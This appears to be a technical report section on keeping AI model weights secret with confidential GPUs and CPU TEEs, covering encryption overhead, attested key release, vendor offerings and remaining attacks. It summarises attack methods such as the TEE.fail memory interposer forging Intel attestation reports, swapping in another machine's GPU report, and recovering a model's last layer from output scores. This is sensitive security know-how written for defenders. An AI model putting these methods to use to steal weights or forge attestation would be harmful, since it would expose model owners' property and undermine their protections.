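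The counter is harder to predict because small messages also advance it. Suppose it stands at 41, and PipeLLM predicts three small messages before the next layer, so it encrypts the layer with counter value 44. If only two messages arrive, PipeLLM sends a one-byte dummy message to move the counter from 43 to 44, then sends the layer. If the counter has already passed 44, PipeLLM has to encrypt the layer again. The CPU can't keep one encrypted copy of each layer and resend it, because the GPU rejects repeated messages.

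The program might also change the data after PipeLLM has encrypted it, so PipeLLM blocks writes to that memory. An attempted write triggers an alert, and PipeLLM discards the old ciphertext. The ciphertext stays in the guest's private memory until PipeLLM has confirmed the prediction.

| Workload on an H100 | Loss without PipeLLM | Loss with PipeLLM |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B and a compressed OPT-175B, weights offloaded | 82.8% to 88.2% | Under 19.6% |
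| OPT-30B, cache offloaded | 33.3% to 52.8% | 5.2% to 14.2% |

Tan and colleagues attribute most of the remaining loss to the link, which carried at most about 40 GB per second in confidential mode even without the encryption delay. When they made every prediction of the order wrong in one test, performance fell by only another 8.3%. They do not mention TDX or another CPU TEE when describing the test machine, so the results may omit some of the overhead of a complete confidential system.

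PipeLLM's dummy messages can also reveal to the host when the server is offloading data and how often PipeLLM's predictions fail. Tan and colleagues say the security consequences are unclear, but the messages contain no weights.

### Direct DMA

None of these benchmarks measures direct DMA to a confidential VM's private memory. Gu and colleagues say the GPU design they studied does not support it. Yin and Wang leave TDISP to future work, and Asad and Grunseid also describe it as a future direction.

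If direct DMA restored the full PCIe rate, the example model would load about 1.3 seconds faster, and offloading would benefit far more. But Tan and colleagues question whether the encryption circuits in a server with two CPUs would be fast enough for eight GPUs. Direct DMA also would not change the overhead of NVLink encryption.

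## How does a model owner decide which machines may decrypt the weights?

A model owner can use attested key release, which means withholding the key to the encrypted weights until a server passes attestation. On a GPU server, both the CPU and the GPU have to pass.

Suppose the owner of the 16 GB example model licenses it to a bank to run in the bank's own data centre. The owner encrypts the weights, sends them to the bank's storage and leaves the key with a key broker, a server that releases keys according to a policy. The policy lists the hardware, firmware and guest software that may receive the key.

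### From request to decryption

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) contains a reference design for the release. On a server with a confidential GPU, it would work roughly as follows.

1. The bank's host starts a confidential VM, assigns a GPU to it and copies in the encrypted weights.
2. The guest asks the broker for the weight key. The broker replies with a nonce, a random number that it will accept only once.
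3. The guest creates a temporary key pair, one public and one private. It obtains a CPU report that includes the nonce and the public key, and a GPU report that includes the nonce.
4. The broker checks the signatures on both reports, the firmware measurements, the hash of the guest's software and the nonce. It also checks that the manufacturers have not revoked any of the certificates.
5. If everything matches the policy, the broker encrypts the weight key with the guest's public key. The guest recovers it with the private key, decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted path.

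These messages pass through the bank's host, which can block them but cannot obtain the key from them. The nonce stops the host from reusing a report it recorded before installing vulnerable firmware. Much as in Graviton, the signed report covers the public key, so the host cannot substitute its own.

Many systems add a second layer called envelope encryption. The weight key is encrypted under a master key that never leaves the broker, and the encrypted key is distributed with the weights. The guest sends the encrypted key to the broker along with its reports.

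### The GPU's identity and measurements

The GPU's evidence depends on the device identity key, a secret that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacture. Gu and colleagues report that only the H100's SEC2 engine can read this key.

The GPU derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from the burned-in secret and measurements of its firmware, so a change to the firmware produces a different key. The GPU signs its reports with the attestation key and uses the device identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key.

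Five certificates connect the attestation key to NVIDIA.

| Certificate | Supplied by | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key for checking reports |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies this chip as a genuine NVIDIA GPU |
| Provisioner | Driver | Belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signed the device's certificate |
| Model | Driver | Links the provisioner to the root; "model" presumably means the GPU model |
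| Root | Driver | NVIDIA's self-signed starting point for the chain |

A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate and a matching certificate chain, so the verifier replaces the root it receives with its own copy. It then checks the signatures, queries an NVIDIA online service to see whether any certificate has been revoked, and requests the report.

The report contains 64 measurements, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware). The verifier uses these versions to download signed lists of correct hashes from NVIDIA, called reference integrity manifests. If any measurement differs from the allowed values, the GPU fails the check. If they all match, the user can put the GPU into its ready state and start work.

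An owner with the source code can rebuild the guest's software and calculate its expected hash. The GPU's firmware is mostly closed, so the owner cannot do the same for it, and a passing report shows only that NVIDIA approved the firmware version.

A model owner who uses another company's verifier may still depend on NVIDIA. Intel Trust Authority, for example, checks both the CPU and the GPU, but it forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service and copies the result into its answer.

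### Matching the GPU to the guest

Two genuine reports can still describe a setup that exposes the weights. Suppose the bank attaches a confidential H100 to an ordinary virtual machine. The GPU's report passes, but once the weight key arrives in the virtual machine's memory, the host can read it. Intel therefore considers a joint check of the CPU and GPU more secure than a check of the GPU alone.

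The bank could also run the approved guest in a confidential VM but attach an ordinary GPU. When the broker requests GPU evidence, the host could supply a report from a real H100 in another rack. The shared nonce would not reveal the switch, because the host could forward it to that H100. If the guest then used the attached GPU, the host could read the weights from that GPU's memory.

The guest's software has to prevent a substitute GPU from decrypting the weights. In the process that Gu and colleagues traced, the verifier and the driver that agrees on keys with the GPU both run inside the confidential VM. The software must check that the GPU that signed the report also holds the session keys, and send the weights only when encrypted with those keys. The CPU report includes a hash of this software, so the broker can confirm that the guest performs the check. The guest can also put a hash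 of the GPU report into the CPU report, which stops the host from pairing either one with a report from another session.

### Identifying the program that gets the key

If a confidential VM starts with all its software in one image, the CPU's launch measurement identifies all of it. But data centres often package programs as containers and use Kubernetes, an open-source system, to start them on many machines as needed. The launch measurement cannot cover containers that start after the VM has launched.

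Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem in a system that puts a whole Kubernetes machine inside one confidential VM. Every program on that machine has the same launch measurement, so if the broker checked nothing else, any of them could request the weight key, including one written to copy the weights. The company therefore gives each workload its own identity, and the broker releases the key only to a particular program started with particular arguments, since the same program might behave differently with other arguments.

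NVIDIA gives each pod, the small group of containers that Kubernetes starts together, its own lightweight confidential VM (*Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*).

An approved image must also prevent administrators from logging in, because anyone who logs in to the guest with full privileges can read the plaintext weights. For ordinary confidential VMs, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* calls for a minimal Linux system with remote login disabled and no administrator command line.

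### Where to keep the key

Anyone who can change the broker's policy can decrypt the weights, so it matters who controls the broker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations for it.

The most convenient key broker is the key service of the cloud that hosts the model. But an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account could find the encrypted weights in storage, change the key-release policy and decrypt them. Running the broker on the owner's own machine avoids this risk. The owner then has to build a secure key server and verify attestation reports correctly, and both are difficult.

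The third option is to run the broker inside the TEE, so the key is created there and never leaves. Some confidential VMs have no suitable permanent storage for the key. One workaround is to keep a TEE running continuously and store the key in its encrypted memory, but a power cut could destroy the only copy.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the broker offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

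These measures protect only the encrypted copy. If the owner trained the model on ordinary servers, a plaintext copy may remain in the owner's storage, where it could be easier to steal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying such copies once the encrypted one is ready, or training the model inside a TEE from the start.

### Hiding weights and hiding prompts

The same hardware can hide the weights from whoever runs the machine and users' prompts from the company that provides the model, but a system can do either without the other. *OpenPcc* (2026), which concerns users' privacy, also distinguishes a provider that controls its own servers from a cloud company that hosts a provider's virtual machine.

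| | Hiding weights from the operator | Hiding prompts from the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the reports | The model owner's key broker | The user's software |
| What they withhold until the check passes | The weight key | The prompt |
| What the guest software must never do | Export the weights | Log or export prompts and answers |
| Who must be able to inspect that software | The model owner | The user, or an auditor the user trusts |

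An owner who only wants to hide the weights can write the guest software and keep its source private. In the bank's case, the broker would release the key to the owner's image, and the weights would stay secret without the bank having to read the code. The bank might still worry about running an unknown program on its network, a concern NVIDIA counts among the trust problems in such arrangements.

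If prompts are to stay hidden from the provider, someone else must be able to inspect the software, because attestation does not reveal a back door in an approved image. Publishing the source code is not enough, since the provider could compile the image from different code.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to check the compiled image. The best known is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file and can compare its hash with the one in the attestation report. Every stage must be reproducible, including the compiler's output, the container and the final image. If the build can't be made reproducible, a reviewer can use binary analysis tools to compare the compiled program with the source. The parties can also use an image that an independent group has built and checked.

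The image is normally not encrypted, so it must not contain secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a general-purpose loader that reveals neither the weights nor the architecture and receives both in encrypted form. An owner can publish this loader for users to inspect without revealing the model.

They say that all parties must be able to audit the source code. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says instead that the parties can usually rely on signed software, agreed measurements, and rules for logging and network access, with source review for more sensitive deployments. But NVIDIA says its design does not protect against a malicious image from the model provider or an application that logs prompts. An owner who wants to hide weights may therefore not need source review, but a user who distrusts the provider does.

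### NVIDIA's reference architecture

*Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Kubernetes*, which NVIDIA last updated in June 2026, is a guide for companies that run someone else's model on their own servers. It divides the work among several parties. The model provider encrypts the weights and approves the measurements. A key-release authority checks the reports and holds the key. The platform operator runs the machines and the network but is not supposed to see the weights or the key.

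The bank in this case would be the platform operator, and the model owner would want the key-release authority to be independent of it. NVIDIA warns that the design does not protect against a compromised administrator of the key-release service. If the bank ran that service itself, its own staff could approve an image that copies the weights.

According to NVIDIA's configuration template, the sample policy checks the CPU's security state and checks the GPU against NVIDIA's reference measurements. In production, the parties must also register the guest image's hash before the broker can release a key. The host has no NVIDIA driver.

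### Cohere's Model Vault

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added an encrypted version of its Model Vault service on 16 September 2026. Each customer gets a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models on a confidential VM and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere's *Security Model* states the goal as hiding prompts and answers from the cloud provider and from Cohere itself, so the encrypted version mainly serves the second aim.

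The customer runs a small proxy program that checks the deployment before sending any prompts. The check differs between the two CPU makers, as Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains.

With AMD processors, the proxy sends a fresh nonce and checks the CPU's evidence itself, while NVIDIA's service checks the GPU. With Intel processors, Intel Trust Authority checks the evidence and issues a signed token that lasts a few minutes. In both cases, the evidence covers a public key whose private half stays in the confidential VM. The proxy encrypts each prompt with that public key, so Cohere's load balancer can forward the prompt but not read it.

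The Intel version leaves better evidence for an audit. Intel signs the token, so an outside party can verify it later. On AMD, the proxy signs its own record with a temporary key, and Cohere says third parties cannot verify this record afterwards.

Cohere's app also displays a verification badge, but Cohere warns customers not to rely on it, because nothing ties the badge to the connection that carries their prompts.

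Kerner (2026) wrote in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that it was not entirely clear at launch whether verification happens once at start-up or on every request. According to Cohere's documentation, the proxy verifies the deployment before each session, and every answer comes with an attestation certificate the customer can check.

The accounts also differ on whether outsiders can inspect the software. Kerner reported that Cohere planned to make the full serving software open source, while the documentation describes the code as already open and reproducible. Until a customer or auditor rebuilds the image from source, a passing check shows only that the deployment runs the image Cohere approved. Even if Cohere's code is open, some firmware and virtual-device software from hardware makers and cloud platforms remains closed.

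### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, designed its Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard, to protect weights from the customer who runs them. It released the standard in September 2026 as a preview for developers, with a software kit and a public test suite.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a key release much like the bank's, with the evidence tied to a particular launch of the program. The broker requires GPU attestation only if the model builder's conditions include it, so an owner who plans to put weights on a GPU should make sure those conditions do.

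The builder can also withdraw access later, presumably by refusing future requests for the key, since a broker cannot erase weights that a guest has already decrypted. An owner who wants withdrawal to take effect quickly would have to require frequent restarts or guest software that deletes the weights when the guest's permission expires.

The public tests provide little evidence about real hardware. All 91 checks use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of the GPU, so passing them shows that the code follows the protocol's rules, but not that it can recognise a genuine H100. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key.

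OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an H100 and on confidential AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. An owner should repeat the exchange on the machines that will hold the weights. Pogorelec points out that even a valid signature does not prove that the genuine chip made it, because an attacker who had extracted the chip's key could also produce one.

### Guidance and developers' plans

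*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels for AI developers. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise what the report requires of confidential computing at those levels:

- The TEE must include protection against physical attacks.
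- The TEE must generate the key that encrypts the weights and store it inside.
- Developers must specify, audit and sign the TEE's code in advance, and the audit must show that the code does not leak the weights.

The second requirement effectively rules out the two more convenient locations for the broker. The first requirement is hard to meet with current GPUs because NVIDIA's threat model for them excludes physical attacks. A developer aiming for level 4 would have to make up for this with locks, guards and monitoring at the data centre, which an owner who rents servers does not control.

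Most developers are probably some way from those levels. Developers do not publish their levels, but a speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave a personal estimate that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the highest level into detailed requirements for AI data centres.

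Anthropic has published the most detailed plan among the developers discussed here. Its 2025 announcement, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, presents the work with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, as a way to secure both Anthropic's weights and users' data. But the paper describes a reference design, so it does not show that Anthropic serves Claude this way.

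NVIDIA reports that Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, use confidential Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, and that Deepgram does the same for its speech models with help from the security company Fortanix. As in the bank's case, the developer gives up control of the hardware. In its brief descriptions, NVIDIA does not say who runs the key broker or which measurements the broker checks.

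A developer that runs its own data centres has less need to protect its weights from an outside operator, but it may still want to limit what its own staff or an intruder can reach. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that systems built for users' privacy will also protect weights, because stealing them would mean breaking the same boundary that protects prompts. The essay forecasts a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such a system by mid-2027, but it cites no confirmation from either company.

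## Which attacks remain once the accelerator is inside the boundary?

With a GPU in confidential mode, an operator who copies the staging buffer or taps the PCIe link gets only ciphertext, and the GPU blocks attempts to read its memory through a BAR window. The most serious known attack gets around these protections without touching the GPU.

### Tapping the CPU's memory

The owner's key broker relies on a signed report from the CPU, so anyone who can forge that report may be able to obtain the weight key. On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that can forge this report on Intel servers. They placed an interposer between a memory module and its slot and recorded the traffic to the DDR5 memory used in current servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equipment cost under $1,000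 second-hand and that a hobbyist could build the interposer with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000.

The interposer records only ciphertext, but server CPUs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address under the same key produces the same ciphertext. NVIDIA's encryption of PCIe traffic avoids this by using a new counter value for every message, but the CPU's memory encryption has no such counter.

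Suppose a program stores three secret digits, one after another, at the same address, and the interposer records the ciphertexts A7, 3C and A7. The attacker can tell, without decrypting anything, that the first and third digits are equal. If the attacker also knows that the first digit is 5, the third must be 5 too.

Code that creates digital signatures is vulnerable to this because it picks values from a small table according to a secret number. Chuang and colleagues matched the ciphertexts of the chosen values with those of the table's entries, which revealed the secret number piece by piece. They recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signature, on a machine that passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date. They also needed control of the host's kernel, which a host administrator already has, because their interposer could observe only one of the server's memory channels.

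The attack is much less suited to reading weights directly. Intel's announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), describes the attack as building a dictionary for "low entropy data", meaning data with few possible values. A 16-byte block of memory holds eight bfloat16 weights, and the same sequence of eight rarely recurs.

A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracts model weights by observing ciphertext. This kind of attack needs encrypted memory, so it applies to models that run in a CPU TEE. It would not work on an H100's HBM, which holds plaintext behind a firewall.

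### From a forged CPU report to the weights

An attacker with the stolen key can sign a TDX report for a program that has no TEE protection. In the earlier example, the bank could run its own program on an ordinary server and forge a report that identifies the program as the owner's approved guest. The report would include a public key that the bank controls.

The broker also requests a GPU report, but the bank can forward a real one from an H100 in another machine, because the report does not identify the confidential VM that is using the GPU. The approved guest software normally prevents this substitution, but a bank that can forge the CPU report does not have to run that software.

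Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the substitution on dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers under TDX. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a Jupyter notebook host and a front end for a language model, then passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

In the bank's case, the broker would encrypt the weight key for the bank's program, which could then decrypt the 16 GB file straight from the disk. The H100's defences would still work, but they would not protect weights decrypted outside the GPU. Chuang and colleagues do not report stealing a model this way, but the remaining step, releasing the key, is the broker's normal procedure after a successful check. Putting a hash of the GPU report in the CPU report would not stop the attack, because a forger can write any hash.

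The result for AMD is narrower than the one for Intel. Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, inside an SEV-SNP guest. Ciphertext Hiding, a feature of AMD's Zen 5 processors, prevents the hypervisor from reading a guest's encrypted memory but does not stop an interposer. Unmitigated Risk says that TEE.fail also extracted AMD attestation keys, but the researchers claim this only for Intel in their own summary.

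An attacker could still steal the weights from an AMD server by extracting the temporary private key that the guest uses to receive the weight key. Chuang and colleagues carried out a similar attack on Secret Network, a blockchain whose computers share one master key. They extracted the private key of one of its SGX enclaves and used it to obtain the master key, without forging any attestation.

### WireTap and Battering RAM

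Two similar attacks became public about a month before TEE.fail. Both work on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| What the interposer does | Records ciphertext | Makes several addresses lead to one memory location | Records ciphertext |
| Intel processors affected | 3rd-generation Xeon | 3rd-generation Xeon | 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
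| Result | Forged SGX reports | Secrets from protected memory | Forged SGX and TDX reports |

The WireTap attack cost under $1,000 and obtained a signing key in less than 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join Secret Network's test network and received the secret from which the network derives its keys.

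Battering RAM changes how memory responds instead of just recording it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the interposer creates aliases, making more than one address lead to the same place in the memory chips. The attacker can then reach protected contents through a second address. *TEE Anchor* traces both Battering RAM and TEE.fail to deterministic encryption.

TEE.fail is the attack that matters for Intel servers with confidential GPUs. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode requires a confidential VM, which Intel provides through TDX. The 3rd-generation Xeons used in the DDR4 attacks do not support TDX, so they cannot run GPUs in that mode.

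### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel responded that TEE.fail does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because it also considers these attacks out of scope.

NVIDIA's published position is less consistent. Two months before the disclosure, Nertney and Mandakolathur mentioned restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks as ways to physically secure a data centre. But they also wrote that confidential computing involves securing hardware interfaces such as the one between the CPU and its memory. NVIDIA's stated goals include stopping interposers on that interface, and TEE.fail shows that current Intel and AMD servers do not meet that goal.

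For an owner who rents from a large cloud company, the CPU makers' position is partly reasonable. Rezabek et al. (2026) describe the usual assumption that the customer trusts the provider to keep the hardware physically safe but does not trust it with software access to any data. A hacker or another tenant cannot normally insert an interposer in the provider's building.

However, the attacker may not need to enter the data centre. A key extracted from one Xeon can sign a report about a program running anywhere. A cloud employee with remote access could copy the encrypted weights, buy a similar server, extract its key at home and use it to sign a forged report for the broker. Physical security at the data centre would not prevent this if the broker accepted reports from any genuine Intel CPU.

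Treating physical attacks as out of scope is even less useful to the model owner in the bank example. The bank owns the server, controls its kernel and can open the machine whenever it likes, so the hardware is not designed to stop the party the owner wants to keep out. Schneier (2025) makes the same objection in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, arguing that physical access is exactly the threat that enclaves are supposed to address.

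Rob Stubbs, a reader commenting on Schneier's post, disagreed. He said the main benefits of TEEs are protection from malicious code on the same machine and proof of which software is running. He argued that protecting a whole computer from physical attack would need anti-tamper mechanisms like those in hardware security modules, the devices that banks and others use to store keys. His description matches what the chips can currently do. But NVIDIA also promises to protect data from a system's owners and operators, and a model owner could easily take that to include physical attacks by an operator.

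### Fixes since TEE.fail

A full fix would make the ciphertext change on every write. Intel's older SGX for personal computers did this, but it could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel switched to deterministic encryption when it extended the limit to 1 TB for servers. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine in current CPUs. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for better hardware is not realistic as of 2026.

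Software can hide some of the repetition. According to a passage that another reader quoted under Schneier's post, the researchers suggest filling half of each 16-byte block with a changing counter. This doubles the memory needed, which is acceptable for a few keys but not for a large model. It also requires rewriting the program that handles the keys.

Most of the practical changes concern who has the hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing lists of approved CPUs and checks that a machine is in a secure cloud. With a list of approved CPUs, the broker would reject a report signed with a key from the employee's own server, because the owner never approved that CPU. *TEE Anchor* similarly proposes that organisations endorse TEE machines. Some of the necessary evidence already exists. Rezabek et al. note that Microsoft's Azure issues attestation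 tokens and that Google signs certificates for the virtual security chips in its cloud.

These measures all depend on someone trustworthy looking after the machine. They work for an owner who trusts the physical security of a cloud company's building but not all of its staff. The bank could still attack a CPU on the approved list, so the owner would need an independent company to house the server, or a physical seal that the bank could not break without being noticed.

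### Opening the GPU package

Memory modules sit in slots so that technicians can replace them, and an attacker can easily connect an interposer at the slot. HBM has no slot, so an attacker would have to open the GPU's package and attach probes without stopping the GPU from working. Gu and colleagues add that dense wiring and protective layers make this difficult.

A successful probe of the H100's HBM would give an attacker plaintext weights, whereas a tap on a memory module yields ciphertext, which the attacker can only compare. In principle, the attacker could record from a few HBM connections at a time and combine the results, because the GPU reads the full model again for each token.

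Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on memory modules using working servers. For HBM, there are only untested judgements, and they conflict. Jain and colleagues think an attacker could read HBM, while Volos and colleagues considered this extremely hard.

Tapping DDR5 turned out to cost less than a hundredth of the earlier estimate, so owners should be cautious about relying on an attack's difficulty for protection. But opening a GPU package is very different from soldering a cheap interposer, and TEE.fail does not show that opening a package will become cheap too.

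The PCIe link is easier to reach than HBM, but the ciphertext sent over it does not repeat. NVIDIA warns in the release notes for Hopper's confidential mode that, if the keys are not replaced, someone with physical or administrator access could record the ciphertext and try to break it or its key. The notes do not describe a successful attack.

### Getting in through the guest

An attacker who takes over the confidential VM does not have to defeat the GPU's hardware. The VM handles the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU, and it has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues therefore say that any compromise of the VM also undermines the GPU's protection.

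If a bug in the model server lets a remote user run code in the guest with the server's privileges, that user can tell the GPU to copy the weights back to the guest, even if the guest has deleted its own copy. The GPU encrypts the data before it crosses PCIe, but the guest has the key. Copying the 16 GB example model would take about two seconds at the roughly 10 GB per second that researchers measured for transfers to newer GPUs. Attestation would probably not reveal the intrusion, because the guest started with the approved software.

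Getting the copy out of the data centre can take much longer. A service that produces 1,000 tokens per second sends about 4 kilobytes of text per second, if each token averages four characters. At that rate, sending 16 GB would take 46 days. A firewall outside the guest that limits outgoing traffic to near its normal level could therefore give the owner time to notice the theft. This limit works against a remote intruder but not against the bank, which runs the network.

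A malicious host can also attack the guest through flaws in the CPU's TEE. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen studies of such flaws, eight on SEV-SNP and four on TDX. One attack, Heckler, uses malicious interrupts from the hypervisor. Another, CacheWarp, undoes selected changes to the guest's state and was the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection, according to Unmitigated Risk's timeline. In February 2025, according to the same timeline, Google found a weak hash in AMD's check of microcode signatures that allowed malicious microcode to load under SEV-SNP.

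CPU makers can often fix flaws like these with firmware or microcode updates, and the broker can refuse to send the key to a machine that has not installed them. The broker can't screen for a flaw that the maker does not yet know about.

Other attacks observe the guest's timing. Flashbots' *T-time attack analysis* (2025) examines one on TDX that can potentially recover data from functions whose running time depends on secrets. The attacker must fully control the host, modify the hypervisor and find the relevant code in the guest. Flashbots, which develops software for Ethereum, concluded that its products were not directly affected because it trusts its cloud providers not to do this. That is a workable business decision, but it requires trusting the hypervisor, which TDX was meant to make unnecessary. An owner who distrusts the operator has to rely on code whose timing does not depend on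 secrets.

### Side channels and memory faults

The leaks that Gu and colleagues found on an H100 in confidential mode, described earlier, did not reveal any weights.

Researchers demonstrated most other GPU attacks with confidential mode off. Gu and colleagues review earlier work on cache side channels, electromagnetic signals, poor isolation between MIG instances and code injection, and note that such attacks typically assume the attacker and victim share direct access to the GPU. NVIDIA's single-GPU confidential mode gives the guest the whole GPU, so no neighbouring tenant can carry out these attacks. An attacker who breaks into the guest would have the necessary access, but could copy the weights more easily with an ordinary command.

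Sharing an accelerator between customers could bring some of these attacks back. NVIDIA applied for a patent on confidential computing across several instances of one processor, which would put different customers' work on the same chip. The MIG channels that Zhang and colleagues found would then become relevant, though someone would first have to test whether they still work in confidential mode.

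The same applies to the Rowhammer attacks *GPUBreach* and *GPUThor*, which flipped bits in graphics memory from a program running on the GPU but were not tested on an H100 in confidential mode. The host cannot simply launch such a program on a protected GPU, because it does not have the guest's keys. Flipping bits in plaintext HBM would also change weights rather than reveal them, unless the attacker could use the errors to gain wider access, as *GPUBreach* did.

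Encryption does not remove the signals that the arithmetic itself gives off, so attacks that use them are harder to rule out. However, Horvath and colleagues showed their electromagnetic attack only on small Jetson computers. Performance counters can also leak data. The H100 disables its own in confidential mode, but the CPU's counters may still leak data. CounterSEVeillance and TELESCOPE, two studies that Gu and colleagues cite, used CPU counters to attack SEV-SNP and TDX.

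An observer can still see the size and timing of encrypted traffic. Gu and colleagues say that encryption makes attacks like Hermes and DeepSniffer more challenging, but not that it makes them impossible. Encryption defeats Hermes as published, because Hermes had to read the weights on the link, but an attack like DeepSniffer might still reveal the model's architecture.

### Learning the model from its answers

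A TEE protects the weights while they are in use, but the service still has to give users the model's answers. A user can collect many answers and train another model to imitate them. The new model behaves similarly but is not a copy of the original weights.

How closely a copy imitates the model depends on the number and choice of queries. In the tests by Zhang, Gong and colleagues described earlier, an attacker who had only an image classifier's answers built a poor copy, but that attacker sent few queries, and a user who sent more could do better.

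Answers can also reveal some weights exactly if the service returns numerical scores. In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal vector h by a weight matrix W to get a score for each token in its vocabulary:

z = Wh.

Suppose h contains two numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens. Every list of scores z is a weighted sum of the same two lists. If a user has received (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), a later answer such as (2, 3, 5) adds no information, because it is twice the first list plus three times the second. The user learns the length of h by counting the independent lists. The lists also determine W, except for a change of coordinates that does not affect the scores.

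In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method on two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and recovered the last layer of each for under $20 in queries. The method does not recover the earlier layers, which contain most of a large model's weights.

An owner can make both kinds of extraction harder by limiting queries, withholding numerical scores and watching for suspicious patterns. The service, not the TEE, provides these controls. In the bank's data centre, the owner would have to build them into the approved guest image, since the bank can send prompts continuously. Hiding prompts from the model provider also makes monitoring harder, because the provider cannot see whether someone is trying to copy the model.

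| Attacker | Access needed | What the attacker obtains | Shown on a confidential GPU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator with a memory interposer, Intel server | The CPU's memory slot and the host's kernel | Forged CPU reports, which could release the weight key | Partly; unprotected programs passed NVIDIA's attestation, but no theft of weights |
| Operator with a memory interposer, AMD server | Same | Keys from inside the guest | No; shown only on the CPU |
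| Attacker who opens the GPU package | Inside of the package, with the GPU running | Plaintext weights from HBM | No; only argued |
| Remote user who exploits the serving software | Network access and a suitable bug | All the weights | No; follows from the guest's control of the GPU |
| Malicious host that exploits a CPU flaw | The hypervisor | Guest data, possibly including the weights or their key | No; shown only on CPU TEEs |
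| Host that watches queues and timing | Shared memory | Activity and approximate transfer sizes, not weights | Yes, on an H100 |
| Program that uses GPU side channels or Rowhammer | The same GPU as the victim | Activity patterns or, with Rowhammer, access to GPU memory | No; shown on GPUs without the mode |
| Attacker with an electromagnetic probe | Close to the chip | Some weights | No; shown on Jetson computers |
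| Ordinary user | Many queries | An imitation, or the last layer if scores are available | No, but the mode does not change the answers |
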